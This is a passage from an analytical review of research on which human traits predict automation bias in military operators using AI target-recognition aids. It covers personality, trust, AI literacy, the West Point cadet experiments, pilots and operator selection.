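Whether the lower reliance did any harm depends on which recommendations the conscientious students rejected. Across all students, 72.9% of the weapon recommendations were followed and 75.7% of decisions were right. If few tasks ran out of time, students accepted roughly 80% of the right advice and 43% of the wrong advice. Accepting every recommendation would have made them right 80% of the time, so on average they relied on the aid too little if only accuracy mattered. But they also accepted a lot of bad advice, and striking an allied tank may be far worse than holding fire. A conscientious student with a low reliance score could have rejected good recommendations, avoided commission errors, or both.

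Lin's experiment suggests that personality matters more when operators are busy. Of 30 correlations between the five traits and the students' behavior under high workload, six were significant, while chance alone would produce one or two. None of the 30 correlations under low workload was significant. Drzakowski's students had only one task, and their conscientiousness did not predict who used the detector or who caught its errors. That fits this pattern, although neither experiment tested serving operators.

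Trust does not seem to explain the effect. In Lin's data, personality was unrelated to how much students said they trusted the aid, and the correlation between trusting the weapon aid and following it was only 0.09.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

One reason trust alone predicts so little may be that operators compare the aid with themselves. Lee and Moray (1994), whose work Chen and Terrence used to interpret their gunner experiment, had people run a simulated pasteurization plant under manual or automatic control. In general, people used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual skill:

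**use the automation if trust − self-confidence > 0**

If operators follow an aid only when they think it is more accurate than they are, a trusting gunner can still ignore a good aid. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time and a gunner 77%. If the gunner believes the aid is right 85% of the time and they are right 95% of the time, they will overrule it. Another gunner may rate the aid at only 70% but themselves at 60%, and follow it. A questionnaire that measured only trust in the aid would wrongly predict that the first gunner relies on it more. Using that result to choose a remedy would also be a mistake, because the first gunner needs to see their own test results more than the aid's.

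Drzakowski manipulated students' self-confidence by telling some, after a practice session, that they had been right on 90% of the images and others that they had been right on 45%, regardless of their actual scores. This raised the first group's confidence above the second's by a little over half a standard deviation. But neither self-confidence nor its combination with trust significantly predicted how often students used the detector or how many of its errors they caught.

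Lee and Moray's operators chose whether to control a process themselves or leave it to the automation, while Drzakowski's students judged one bag at a time with the image in front of them. A gunner's decision about a label is more like the students' task, so general self-confidence may matter less than how sure the gunner is about that particular vehicle.

### Questionnaires and wrong advice

Of the questionnaires, complacency scales are the closest in content to automation bias. Complacency means checking an automated system less well than one should, and complacency potential is a person's general tendency to do so. Drzakowski used a questionnaire from 1993, which had a reliability of 0.65 in that sample, the lowest of the scales in the thesis. In the 20-item version that Lin describes, people rate statements about everyday automation, including one about worrying that cruise control might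 fail near a police speed trap. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, developed a replacement because researchers' understanding of complacency had changed in the 25 years since the original. They treat complacency potential as similar to trust but distinct from it.

Drzakowski's thesis is especially useful because it relates several questionnaires to the same behavior, the share of the detector's wrong recommendations that a student rejected. The figures come from the 124 students who had to use the detector. The figures for trust and self-confidence are standardized regression coefficients, and the others are correlations.

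| Questionnaire | Completed | Relationship with rejecting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency potential | Before the task | −0.06 |
| Trust in the detector | Before the task | −0.15 |
| Self-confidence | Before the task | 0.01 |
| Conscientiousness | Before the task | 0.03 |
| Extraversion | Before the task | 0.04 |
| Trust in the detector | After the task | −0.36 |

Only the last figure is statistically significant, and it is not useful for selection because the students' behavior may have caused their trust. Students who noticed few errors would naturally have trusted the detector more afterward.

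The complacency result does not rule out a weak relationship. With 124 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.23 to 0.12. Drzakowski also points out that complacency may appear mainly when an operator has several jobs to do, as a gunner does and these students did not. But if −0.06 is about right, the scale would hardly help a service choose operators. If the service rejected the fifth of its candidates with the highest complacency scores, about 22% of those rejected would be among the fifth who accept the most wrong advice, compared with 20% if it rejected candidates at random.

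A service that rejected trusting candidates could also make under-reliance worse. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in another X-ray task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many participants relied too little on both.

Evidence from military personnel is thin and mostly concerns attitudes. Lyons and Guznov's fighter pilots reported how much they trusted a system. Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, included a military group but asked about trust in consumer technology. Ranes and colleagues recorded behavior and found no link with trust propensity, but they studied only 17 aviators. None of these studies tested whether more trusting personnel were more likely to follow an aid when it was wrong,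 so they don't justify a commander keeping a gunner away from an aid because of a trust questionnaire.

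## Knowledge of AI

A gunner who understands how image-recognition software learns, and what confuses it, might judge an aid better than one who has only a general sense of whether machines are reliable. Education researchers call this knowledge AI literacy, a broad term that also covers skill in using AI and evaluating its output. They often assume that AI literacy protects people from automation bias. *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education*, for example, states that students with too little AI literacy are more prone to automation bias. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) argues that students with more of it use AI just as much but check it more. Both papers use these claims as theoretical starting points. However, the largest experiment with a military task suggests that people who know a little about AI may follow it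 more than people who know nothing about it.

### The nine-country experiment

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) predicted this pattern and then tested it on about 9,000 adults. The survey took place in 2022 in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea and urban parts of China and Russia.

Respondents looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft, with part of it hidden. After most answers, a teammate recommended an identification, and the respondent could switch. The teammate was either an "AI algorithm" or a "human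 analyst," and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

They summarized what each person knew about AI in an AI background index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines three scores:

- knowledge, from two quiz questions about AI (one-fifth of the index);
- familiarity, meaning whether the person had heard about AI from friends or family, in the news or elsewhere (two-fifths);
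- experience, meaning programming experience and use of applications that the person recognized as AI (two-fifths).

Knowledge counts for less in the index because the quiz was very hard, and only 25 people answered both questions correctly. The index therefore mostly measures exposure. Someone who scored 0 on the quiz, 0.5 for familiarity and 0.55 for experience would have an index of 0.42, well above the average of 0.23.

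The table shows how often the statistical model predicts that people switch after AI advice, with other characteristics held at their averages.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

All four curves rise and then fall. Familiarity has the largest effect, although it is the weakest measure of what a person understands. The people most familiar with AI still switch slightly more than those least familiar with it.

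### Where the curve peaks

The model adds a squared term so that the curve can bend. If x is a person's index, the change in the log-odds of switching, compared with someone whose index is zero, is:

**change in log-odds = 1.289x − 1.547x²**

This expression peaks at x = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so most people are on the rising part of the fitted curve. Taken literally, the curve implies that a little more exposure to AI would make a typical person switch more often.

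In the raw averages, which have no statistical adjustment, switching instead peaks at an index of about 0.22, close to the average respondent's score, then declines and levels off above about 0.31. The fitted curve controls for country, age, education and other characteristics, while the raw averages mix people from nine countries. The curve's formula also forces it to fall as steeply as it rose, regardless of how the few people with high scores behaved. Trainers would worry about recruits with average knowledge if they relied on the raw averages, and about those who know more than most if they relied on the fitted curve.

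The low switching rate predicted at the top of the index is also less reliable than it looks, because it extrapolates beyond the data. If the rate is 20% for people with no AI background, the formula predicts 24% at the average index, 25% at the peak and 16% at an index of 1. But the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background.

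The knowledge curve has a similar problem. Its highest point represents the 25 people with perfect quiz scores, who together would have had AI advice in only about 110 rounds. Even if those rounds were independent, a measured switching rate of 16% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

The evidence that switching first rises with AI background is reasonably good, because the sample was large and the prediction was made in advance. The evidence that it then falls is weaker, because a curve that rose and then flattened could also produce the statistically significant squared term. Either way, the differences are small. Over 100 rounds with AI advice, a person at the peak would switch about five more times than a person at the bottom, so the index would reveal little about any one recruit.

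### Is a little knowledge dangerous?

Horowitz and Kahn compare their result to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who are bad at a task tend to overestimate their ability. In later research on beginners, Sanchez and Dunning found that a little learning could produce overconfidence. On this account, people who know a little about AI think they understand it and trust it too much, while experts know its limits.

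To test that explanation, a researcher would need to compare what people know about AI with what they think they know, but the index does not measure the difference. It also counts hearing about AI in the news as background, so a person could reach the peak through exposure alone, without any false sense of expertise.

A larger problem is that Horowitz and Kahn counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so people at the peak might follow more wrong advice, more right advice, or both.

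The count may include changes unrelated to the advice. Kahn and colleagues later reanalyzed 702 of the youngest university-educated respondents. In their summary statistics, these people changed 23% of their answers after a recommendation, but in their comparison of human and AI advisers, the average switching rates are only about 12%. If the lower figure counts only changes toward the advice, about half of all changes went against it, as would happen if people changed their answers at random. The curve could then partly reflect who answered inconsistently.

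Most respondents also had good reason to accept help. On average they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is right 53% of the time and believes that an extensively tested AI is right 80% of the time should expect the AI to be right in about 78% of the cases where they disagree, and so should nearly always switch. The advice was actually right only about half the time, but respondents could not have known this from the descriptions. Given what they had been told, people at the peak may have responded most sensibly, while those at both ends may have been too reluctant to switch.

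The curve also includes the harder rounds, where following the advice was not automation bias because nobody could check it. Kahn and colleagues explain that one of the three identifying features was completely hidden in these rounds, so respondents could not confirm the answer by eye. People switched more often in these rounds than in the others.

Horowitz and Kahn did account for whether the advice was right in one additional analysis, which covered only switches that corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of these switches that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is the best evidence in the experiment that knowing about AI helps people choose when to follow it. However, the measure ignores every round in which a person kept their answer, so someone who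 made a single good switch and rejected all other advice, right or wrong, would score 100%.

The survey's date also matters, because chatbots were not yet in wide use. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person still knows so little about AI that the results would not change, but they acknowledge that greater exposure since 2022 explains some of the higher scores among the West Point cadets they tested in 2025. A recruit who uses a chatbot every day would now score higher for experience without having learned how software confuses a truck with a tank. The same index score therefore describes a different kind of person now than it did at the time of the survey.

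### Trust and self-confidence in the same experiment

Horowitz and Kahn also measured trust in AI, using seven statements such as "I find artificial intelligence sinister." People with above-average trust switched substantially more often when the AI had finished its testing, but this made little difference among people with below-average trust. This is partly good, since people who respond to evidence of testing are using relevant information, but distrustful operators may be harder to persuade with an aid's test results.

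The paper is inconsistent about the overall effect of trust. According to the text, people with more positive attitudes toward AI were more likely to accept its recommendations. But the regression coefficient for AI sentiment is negative (−0.274 in the model with the background index), which would mean they switched less. The regression may use a reversed scale, although the trust score doesn't appear to be reversed. Its average is 0.57 out of 1, which fits a group in which 73% saw many beneficial uses for AI and 62% found it exciting. The coefficient is also not significant at the 5% level. The effect is tiny either way, because a one-standard-deviation difference in trust changes the predicted switching rate by less than 1 percentage point.

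Horowitz and Kahn measured self-confidence by practice scores rather than by asking people how confident they were. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The top scorers also paid more attention to how the AI was described. They switched 20% of the time when it was well tested and 16% when it was not. When the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, people switched about 24% of the time regardless of their practice score.

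These practice scores depended heavily on luck. Their standard deviation was 1.21, close to the 1.12 that pure guessing would produce. But respondents saw their scores, so even a lucky one could have made them more confident. Drzakowski tested this more directly by giving students false scores, and found no significant effect on how they used the detector. The 7-point difference in the aircraft task may therefore reflect confidence, a small difference in real skill, or both.

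### Knowledge and wrong advice

The later study by Kahn and colleagues comes closest to directly testing whether AI knowledge prevents commission errors. They analysed who followed the AI in 870 easier rounds where it was wrong, using data from both the cadets and the 702 members of the public. This time, their index of AI background gave equal weight to knowledge, familiarity and experience, and counted a technical degree as experience. Neither AI background (coefficient 0.069, standard error 0.116) nor beliefs about AI predicted following wrong advice.

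The result does not rule out a modest effect. The standard errors suggest that the model measures AI background in standard deviations. If so, when one person follows 18% of wrong advice, someone whose AI background is one standard deviation higher could plausibly follow between 16% and 23%. The model also has no squared term, so it would miss a tendency to follow wrong advice that rises and then falls as AI background increases. And because the model controls for being a cadet, this coefficient would exclude any benefit that the cadets as a group got from knowing more about AI.

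Other studies disagree about whether knowing more about AI makes people more or less willing to use it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports, from cross-country data and six further studies, that people who knew less about AI were typically more interested in having it do things for them. They were also more likely to see AI as magical, but their greater interest did not depend on thinking it more capable. In contrast, the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a survey in four European countries in which people with higher AI literacy trusted AI health information more.

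Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least AI background switched their answers less than those in the middle. This may not conflict with the findings of Tully and colleagues, because wanting a machine to write a poem is different from giving up one's own answer when a machine disagrees. Tully and colleagues also found that the link between knowing less about AI and wanting to use it depended on whether a task seemed to require uniquely human qualities. Sorting aircraft by wing shape probably doesn't, so awe at AI may have little effect on how operators use a target recognition aid.

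### People who say they understand AI

A more troubling result concerns people who say they are technically knowledgeable. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. They then rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire.

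Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21. Someone one standard deviation above average in claimed understanding would overestimate by about 4.3 problems instead of 3.5. They did no worse on the problems (a correlation of −0.06).

A second study offered 245 ChatGPT users money for accurate self-assessment and found almost the same correlation, 0.20. Participants who claimed more technical understanding were also less able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones (−0.21). This matters more for a gunner, who has to know which identifications to doubt. The equivalent correlation in the first study was weaker and not significant.

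Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use AI well. The data support a narrower conclusion because participants rated their own literacy, and those who generally think highly of themselves would tend to claim both more knowledge and higher scores. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge the problem of self-ratings, but say they did not measure AI literacy among people who solved the problems without ChatGPT, which would have let them check for this effect. They also did not measure how often anyone followed a wrong answer from ChatGPT, so the studies do not show that self-described experts have more automation bias.

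Self-ratings remain common in new research on reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) asked 121 people to rate themselves on eight statements, including whether they could skillfully use AI in their daily work. Only 25 people were in the top group, too few to estimate precisely how the most AI-literate people behave. Answers to the only negatively worded statement were barely consistent with answers to the rest, and 15 people said they were never alert to privacy and security problems, possibly because they misread the statement.

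### Knowing the task and knowing the aid

Knowledge of the subject may protect people from automation bias better than knowledge of AI does. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI supplied a wrong label, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and members of the public 75.5%, a significant difference. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI. They also did not differ significantly when the AI gave only written reasoning, so a persuasive argument may weaken the protection that expertise provides. Feeling familiar with a subject may have a different effect from expertise. *Knowing About Knowing* cites a study in which people who considered themselves very familiar with the subject trusted an intelligent assistant more but relied on it less.

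The most useful knowledge for a gunner is probably about one particular aid. Suppose an aid labels vehicles correctly 95% of the time when they are in full view and 60% of the time when they are partly hidden. If one vehicle in seven is partly hidden, the aid's overall accuracy is 90%. A gunner who is right 77% of the time in both situations but knows only the overall figure would do best to accept every label.

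A gunner who knew that the aid was weak on partly hidden vehicles could accept its labels for vehicles in full view and rely on their own judgment for partly hidden ones. This would raise accuracy from 90% to about 92.4% and eliminate commission errors on partly hidden vehicles. If the gunner's errors are unrelated to the aid's, the aid is right in about 85% of their disagreements over vehicles in full view but only 31% of those over partly hidden ones.

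Neither the two quiz questions nor the literacy questionnaires test for this kind of knowledge. A service could test for it by showing gunners 40 images and asking which ones the aid will mislabel. If the gunners who predict best also follow wrong advice less often in a separate test, without rejecting good advice more often, the prediction test would be a useful measure of knowledge.

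## Military training and experience

Armed forces already record each soldier's training and length of service, so these would be the easiest predictors of automation bias to use if they proved accurate. Training gives soldiers practice at deciding under pressure, and those who serve for years learn how equipment fails, so both could reduce the bias. They could also increase it, since soldiers learn to follow procedures, and people who work for years with a reliable aid see few errors.

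### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets the same aircraft task that Horowitz and Kahn had given the public in 2022. They emailed the survey to 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 45% completed it for a little course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The average age was about 22 in both groups, but 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the comparison group.

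Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against a guide to the aircraft. Cadets made commission errors, switching to wrong advice, less than half as often as the public (3.9% of trials compared with 9.0%). A regression that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and beliefs about AI gave higher rates, but the cadets' rate was still less than half the public's (8.3% compared with 18.2%).

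Cadets also responded to how thoroughly their adviser was said to have been tested. They switched answers 8.5% of the time when it was described as having finished testing and 4.6% when it was not. The public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of better calibration, and it was a sensible use of the information. But the description applied to the adviser in general, so it could not help cadets identify which recommendations were wrong.

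The cadets' low switching rates may also reflect a reluctance to take any advice. Because the recommendations were right only half the time, at random, they contradicted people's first answers in about half of all rounds. If the 8.5% counts only switches toward the advice, cadets accepted about 17% of the contradictory advice from a supposedly well-tested adviser. That reluctance helped the cadets here because the advice was poor, but with a good target recognition aid it could lead to many misidentifications.

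### Two error rates from one experiment

The lower pair of error rates appears to count all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues don't say this, but the numbers of rounds they report are close to what it would imply. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have had about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The paper reports 516. For the public, the same calculation gives 1,560, and the paper reports 1,592.

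If the advice was wrong in half of these rounds, the two sets of figures agree:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Adjusted estimate from the regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after right advice | 229 | 718 |
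| Share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated share of rounds with right advice | 89% | 90% |

Someone who wants to know how often people follow wrong advice should therefore use the higher pair, 8.3% and 18.2%.

Even those rates include rounds in which the participant could not have made a commission error, because their first answer was already wrong and matched the advice. If first answers were as accurate as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), cadets followed about 10% of the wrong advice that contradicted a correct first answer, and the public followed about 35%. If the public's accuracy had risen to 65% after practice, its figure would be about 28%, still much higher than the cadets'.

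The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less useful. Kahn and colleagues report almost the same rate of algorithm aversion in both groups, at 44.4% and 45.1%. But they define following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly seems to count as rejecting the advice. Otherwise, the figures would mean that cadets rejected 89% of correct advice, even though their practice scores suggest that only about 23% of it contradicted their own answers.

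The true rejection rates depend on how often first answers were right in these rounds, which the paper does not report. Cadets rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted them if their first answers were right 77% of the time, and about two-thirds if they were right 65% of the time. The data therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that cadets were as averse to good advice as the public, or its finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

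The experiment also provides little information about individual cadets. On average, each saw about one piece of wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, and if the conditions were independent from round to round, about 28% saw none. The regression did little to explain who made errors (pseudo R² of 0.024). Even if West Point cadets are less prone to automation bias as a group, a military service could not use these data to identify the exceptions.

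### Whether training caused the gap

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the gap to training, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove this. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the study suggests such training could be effective, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now."

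West Point teaches cadets about AI, and they scored 0.53 on the knowledge part of the AI background index, compared with 0.27 for the public. But within the experiment, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The curve from the nine-country experiment doesn't explain the gap between cadets and the public either, because it predicts nearly equal switching for the two groups, about 25% for cadets and 24% for the public. Kahn and colleagues point out that the cadets' average index of 0.41 is further along that curve than the public's 0.25, but 0.41 is almost exactly at the fitted peak, where people switch most.

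This comparison is rough because the two studies calculated the index differently. With the original weights, the cadets' average would be about 0.39, still close to the peak. But the unadjusted averages in the nine-country experiment peaked at a much lower index value, about 0.22, which would put the cadets past the peak.

The cadets' response to human advisers is stronger evidence against AI education as the explanation. Cadets switched after 6.5% of AI recommendations and the public after 12.1%. For human analysts, the figures were 6.1% and 11.1%. Cadets therefore switched a little over half as often as the public with either kind of adviser. Lessons about the weaknesses of AI should have reduced switching mainly when the adviser was an AI. Both a general habit of sticking to one's own answer and greater skill at the task fit these figures better.

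Cadets were better at the task. In practice they were right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. Their skill gave cadets less reason to accept a stranger's answer and a better chance of noticing when it was wrong.

The regression adjusted for practice scores, but these depended heavily on luck, as they did in the full nine-country sample. Judging by a comparison with pure guessing, only about a fifth of the variation in the public's scores reflected real differences between people. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only a small part of the effect of skill, and the rest would look like an effect of being a cadet.

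Effort may matter as much as skill. The public's score of 52% on a matching task suggests that many of them did not understand it or did not try. If a fifth of the public answered at random both before and after the advice, that group would change a right answer to a wrong one in a quarter of the rounds with wrong advice, which would account for about 5 of the public's 18 percentage points. Cadets had reason to take the task seriously, since their course director had invited them and they expect to use such systems in combat.

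West Point also selects its students, and those who apply have chosen a military career. The researchers compared these students with young people from nine countries, not with American students who had similar grades or had applied to West Point and not been admitted. The two surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became common in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying aircraft does not require knowledge of technology. Their argument is reasonable for participants' first answers, but less so for their decisions to accept an AI's advice.

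The experiment had no untrained cadets to compare with the trained ones. The youngest participant was 21, so most had probably been at the academy for some time. Testing cadets in their first week and again before graduation would show whether they change, though some of that change would come from growing older.

### Serving soldiers and strike decisions

Cadets have not yet commanded troops or approved a strike. In the largest recent experiment with military personnel, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested 2,015 people in Israel for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and asked participants to decide on strikes. Some participants received intelligence from the AI and others from human analysts.

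In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

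The Israeli result shows that participants did not favor AI over human analysts, but it does not show that they relied on either one appropriately. If officers approved 90% of unsound strikes that a human analyst proposed and 80% of equally unsound strikes that an AI proposed, they would seem averse to AI in a comparison of the two sources, yet still follow most of its bad advice. Measuring automation bias would require proposals that the evidence on the screen contradicts.

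The results also depend on the task. Cadets labeling aircraft treated AI and human advice almost alike, while Israeli personnel deciding whether to risk civilian lives preferred human advice. A soldier may readily accept an AI's label but hesitate over a strike based on it, so testing personnel on one of these decisions may not predict how they will make the other.

Trust in military AI varied with individual predispositions, according to the study's abstract, which is reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). A reader who posted a summary of the paper's tables under Schneier's article reported that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful toward the adversary approved more strikes. If that summary is right, these traits predict willingness to use force, which is not the same as automation bias.

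It is hard to know how well the experiment represents real operations. The paper describes reports that many Israeli operators in Gaza approved suggestions from Lavender, an AI system that searches for suspected combatants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues say that early reports of operators deciding within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. Even so, participants in a study know that researchers are watching and that nobody will die, and they may examine a proposal more carefully than they would on the fiftieth decision of a shift.

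### What senior officers say about AI

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied a much more experienced group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were between 36 and 55 years old, and future generals and admirals will come from this group. In October 2023, each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI technology in a major war. The descriptions varied randomly in nine ways, including the AI's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians it killed. The officers rated their trust in each technology on a scale that Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

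| Feature of the AI | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision | 0.59 |
| Shared human and machine control | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

International regulation also raised trust, by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China or an American ally used the same technology made no significant difference.

These are reasonable attitudes. The officers trusted accurate systems more, much as the cadets gave more weight to a well-tested adviser. Lushenko argues that the results contradict claims that soldiers defer uncritically to machines, but the survey gave the officers no AI recommendations to defer to. An officer may sincerely prefer precise systems under human control and still approve a wrong target that the software ranked first.

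In an earlier paper, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) argues that officers can approve technologies they do not trust.

The war college survey found only limited differences in trust between ranks, which Lushenko attributes to a strong professional culture. However, nearly all the respondents were senior officers, so the survey provides little evidence of how a colonel differs from a new lieutenant or a sergeant. When a scenario appeared again at the end, officers gave it the same rating 87% of the time. But the survey took only minutes, so this consistency does not show that their attitudes would last through a posting.

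### What long experience does to pilots

Kahn and colleagues call their cadet study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and there is little research comparing veteran operators with novices on the same identification aid. Airline pilots are the closest substitute for veteran operators because they spend thousands of hours with automation that is nearly always right.

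In a 1998 experiment reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make omission and commission errors. The pilots flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The researchers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect on errors.

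Pilots who said they felt personally accountable, regardless of what the researchers had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. This could be a useful individual difference because commanders can encourage a sense of accountability. But the researchers looked for the pattern only after the experiment, and pilots may have reported feeling accountable because they had just checked the instruments carefully.

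Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing expected evidence that had not been there. If gunners do the same, a gunner may honestly recall an enemy outline that was never on the screen, so an evaluator can't rely on asking gunners afterward why they accepted a label. Eye tracking, or a record of which displays the gunner opened, would be better evidence.

Novices make similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Students with the aid had much lower response rates than those who relied on instruments alone. The error rates of the students and the professional pilots show that professional experience does not eliminate automation bias, but they do not show which group was more biased, because the groups did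 different tasks.

In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a large US airline and found that those with more experience of automation felt more comfortable with it. Their comfort may be justified, since the automation on these aircraft is very reliable. It would be a problem only if more comfortable pilots also checked the automation less, which an attitude survey cannot show.

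A more worrying effect is the loss of the skill needed to check an aid. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots performed five basic instrument maneuvers without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but performed all five below the standard for a US airline transport pilot certificate. Earlier studies had found that pilots get fewer chances to practice such skills over time, partly because of advanced automation.

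A gunner who has used a 90% accurate aid for years could also lose skill. Suppose the gunner's unaided accuracy falls from 85% to 70%. If the gunner's errors are unrelated to the aid's, the aid used to be right in about 61% of their disagreements and is now right in about 79%. The gunner should therefore follow the aid more often than before, but will not see why if they still believe they are 85% accurate. The gunner has also become worse at spotting the aid's wrong labels, and so could both reject more good advice and accept more bad advice.

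Some expertise may be the wrong kind for catching an automated aid's mistakes. Mosier argues in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that automated cockpits require pilots to shift from intuition toward analysis. Similarly, an experienced gunner may recognize a vehicle at a glance through an ordinary sight, but to catch an aid's mistake, the gunner may have to notice that the label, the map and the time of the last report cannot all be correct. Years of recognizing vehicles would help less with noticing such inconsistencies than with identifying a vehicle by sight.

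### Comparing new and long-serving operators

Comparing the average scores of a service's newest and longest-serving gunners on the same test could mislead, because some gunners leave. Suppose half of all new gunners follow 40% of wrong labels and the other half follow 20%, an average of 30%. If two-thirds of the first group and one-third of the second leave within ten years, those who remain will follow about 27% on average, even if nobody has changed. Long service would then seem to reduce automation bias. Retesting the same gunners every year or two, and comparing each one only with their own earlier scores, would avoid this problem.

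Rank is harder to study because promotion changes the job. A sergeant may compare a label with the thermal image, while the colonel who approves the strike sees a summary prepared by others. The colonel has more experience but less of the evidence that could expose a mistake, and may reasonably assume that someone has already checked the evidence. If colonels approve more wrong targets than sergeants do, the summaries could be the cause, rather than the colonels themselves. A fair comparison would give both the same evidence, and a separate test of colonels would use the kind of summary they actually see. Kahn and colleagues recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other military branches, and mid- and late-career officers.

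## Selecting operators

Length of service and rank are poor predictors of who will follow a wrong label, so an armed force that wants gunners who are less likely to do so has to test them. It must define the behavior it wants to predict, find a test, estimate the test's validity, set a cut-off score and check for side effects of selecting this way. Military psychologists have long experience with these steps, but they have mostly used them to predict training results, not how people respond to a faulty aid.

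### Defining the behavior

The service first has to weigh commission errors against the rejection of good advice. Suppose two candidates each initially disagree with an aid in 100 cases, and the aid is right in 73 of them. The first candidate follows 50% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, while the second follows 90% and 40%. The second makes twice as many commission errors but only about 18 mistakes in all, compared with about 42 for the first, who rejects half of the right advice.

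The first candidate is still the better choice if following wrong advice does nine times as much harm as rejecting right advice. The two candidates are equally good when it does a little over five times as much harm. A commander has to choose this ratio, preferably before anyone sees the candidates' scores, because it can't be derived from test data.

Which errors matter most also depends on the aid's own mix of false alarms and misses. The service wants to know what a gunner will do six months after a course, when the aid has become routine, but the gunner's errors are easiest to count in the last week of the course.

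### What the Air Force review found

The broadest evidence on possible tests comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Brady and colleagues pooled studies of people working with automated systems and calculated how strongly each trait correlated with performance.

| Trait | Correlation with performance | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial ability | 0.52 | 27% |
| Working memory | 0.43 | 18% |
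| Self-rated attentional control | 0.33 | 11% |
| Video-game experience | 0.30 | 9% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 7% |

The first two correlations are high by the standards of personnel selection, but they are correlations with performance, not automation bias. Complacency was the closest thing to automation bias on the researchers' list, and they found too few comparable studies to estimate how any trait relates to it. As in the Army experiments, good spatial ability may make people better at the task without making them more skeptical of wrong labels.

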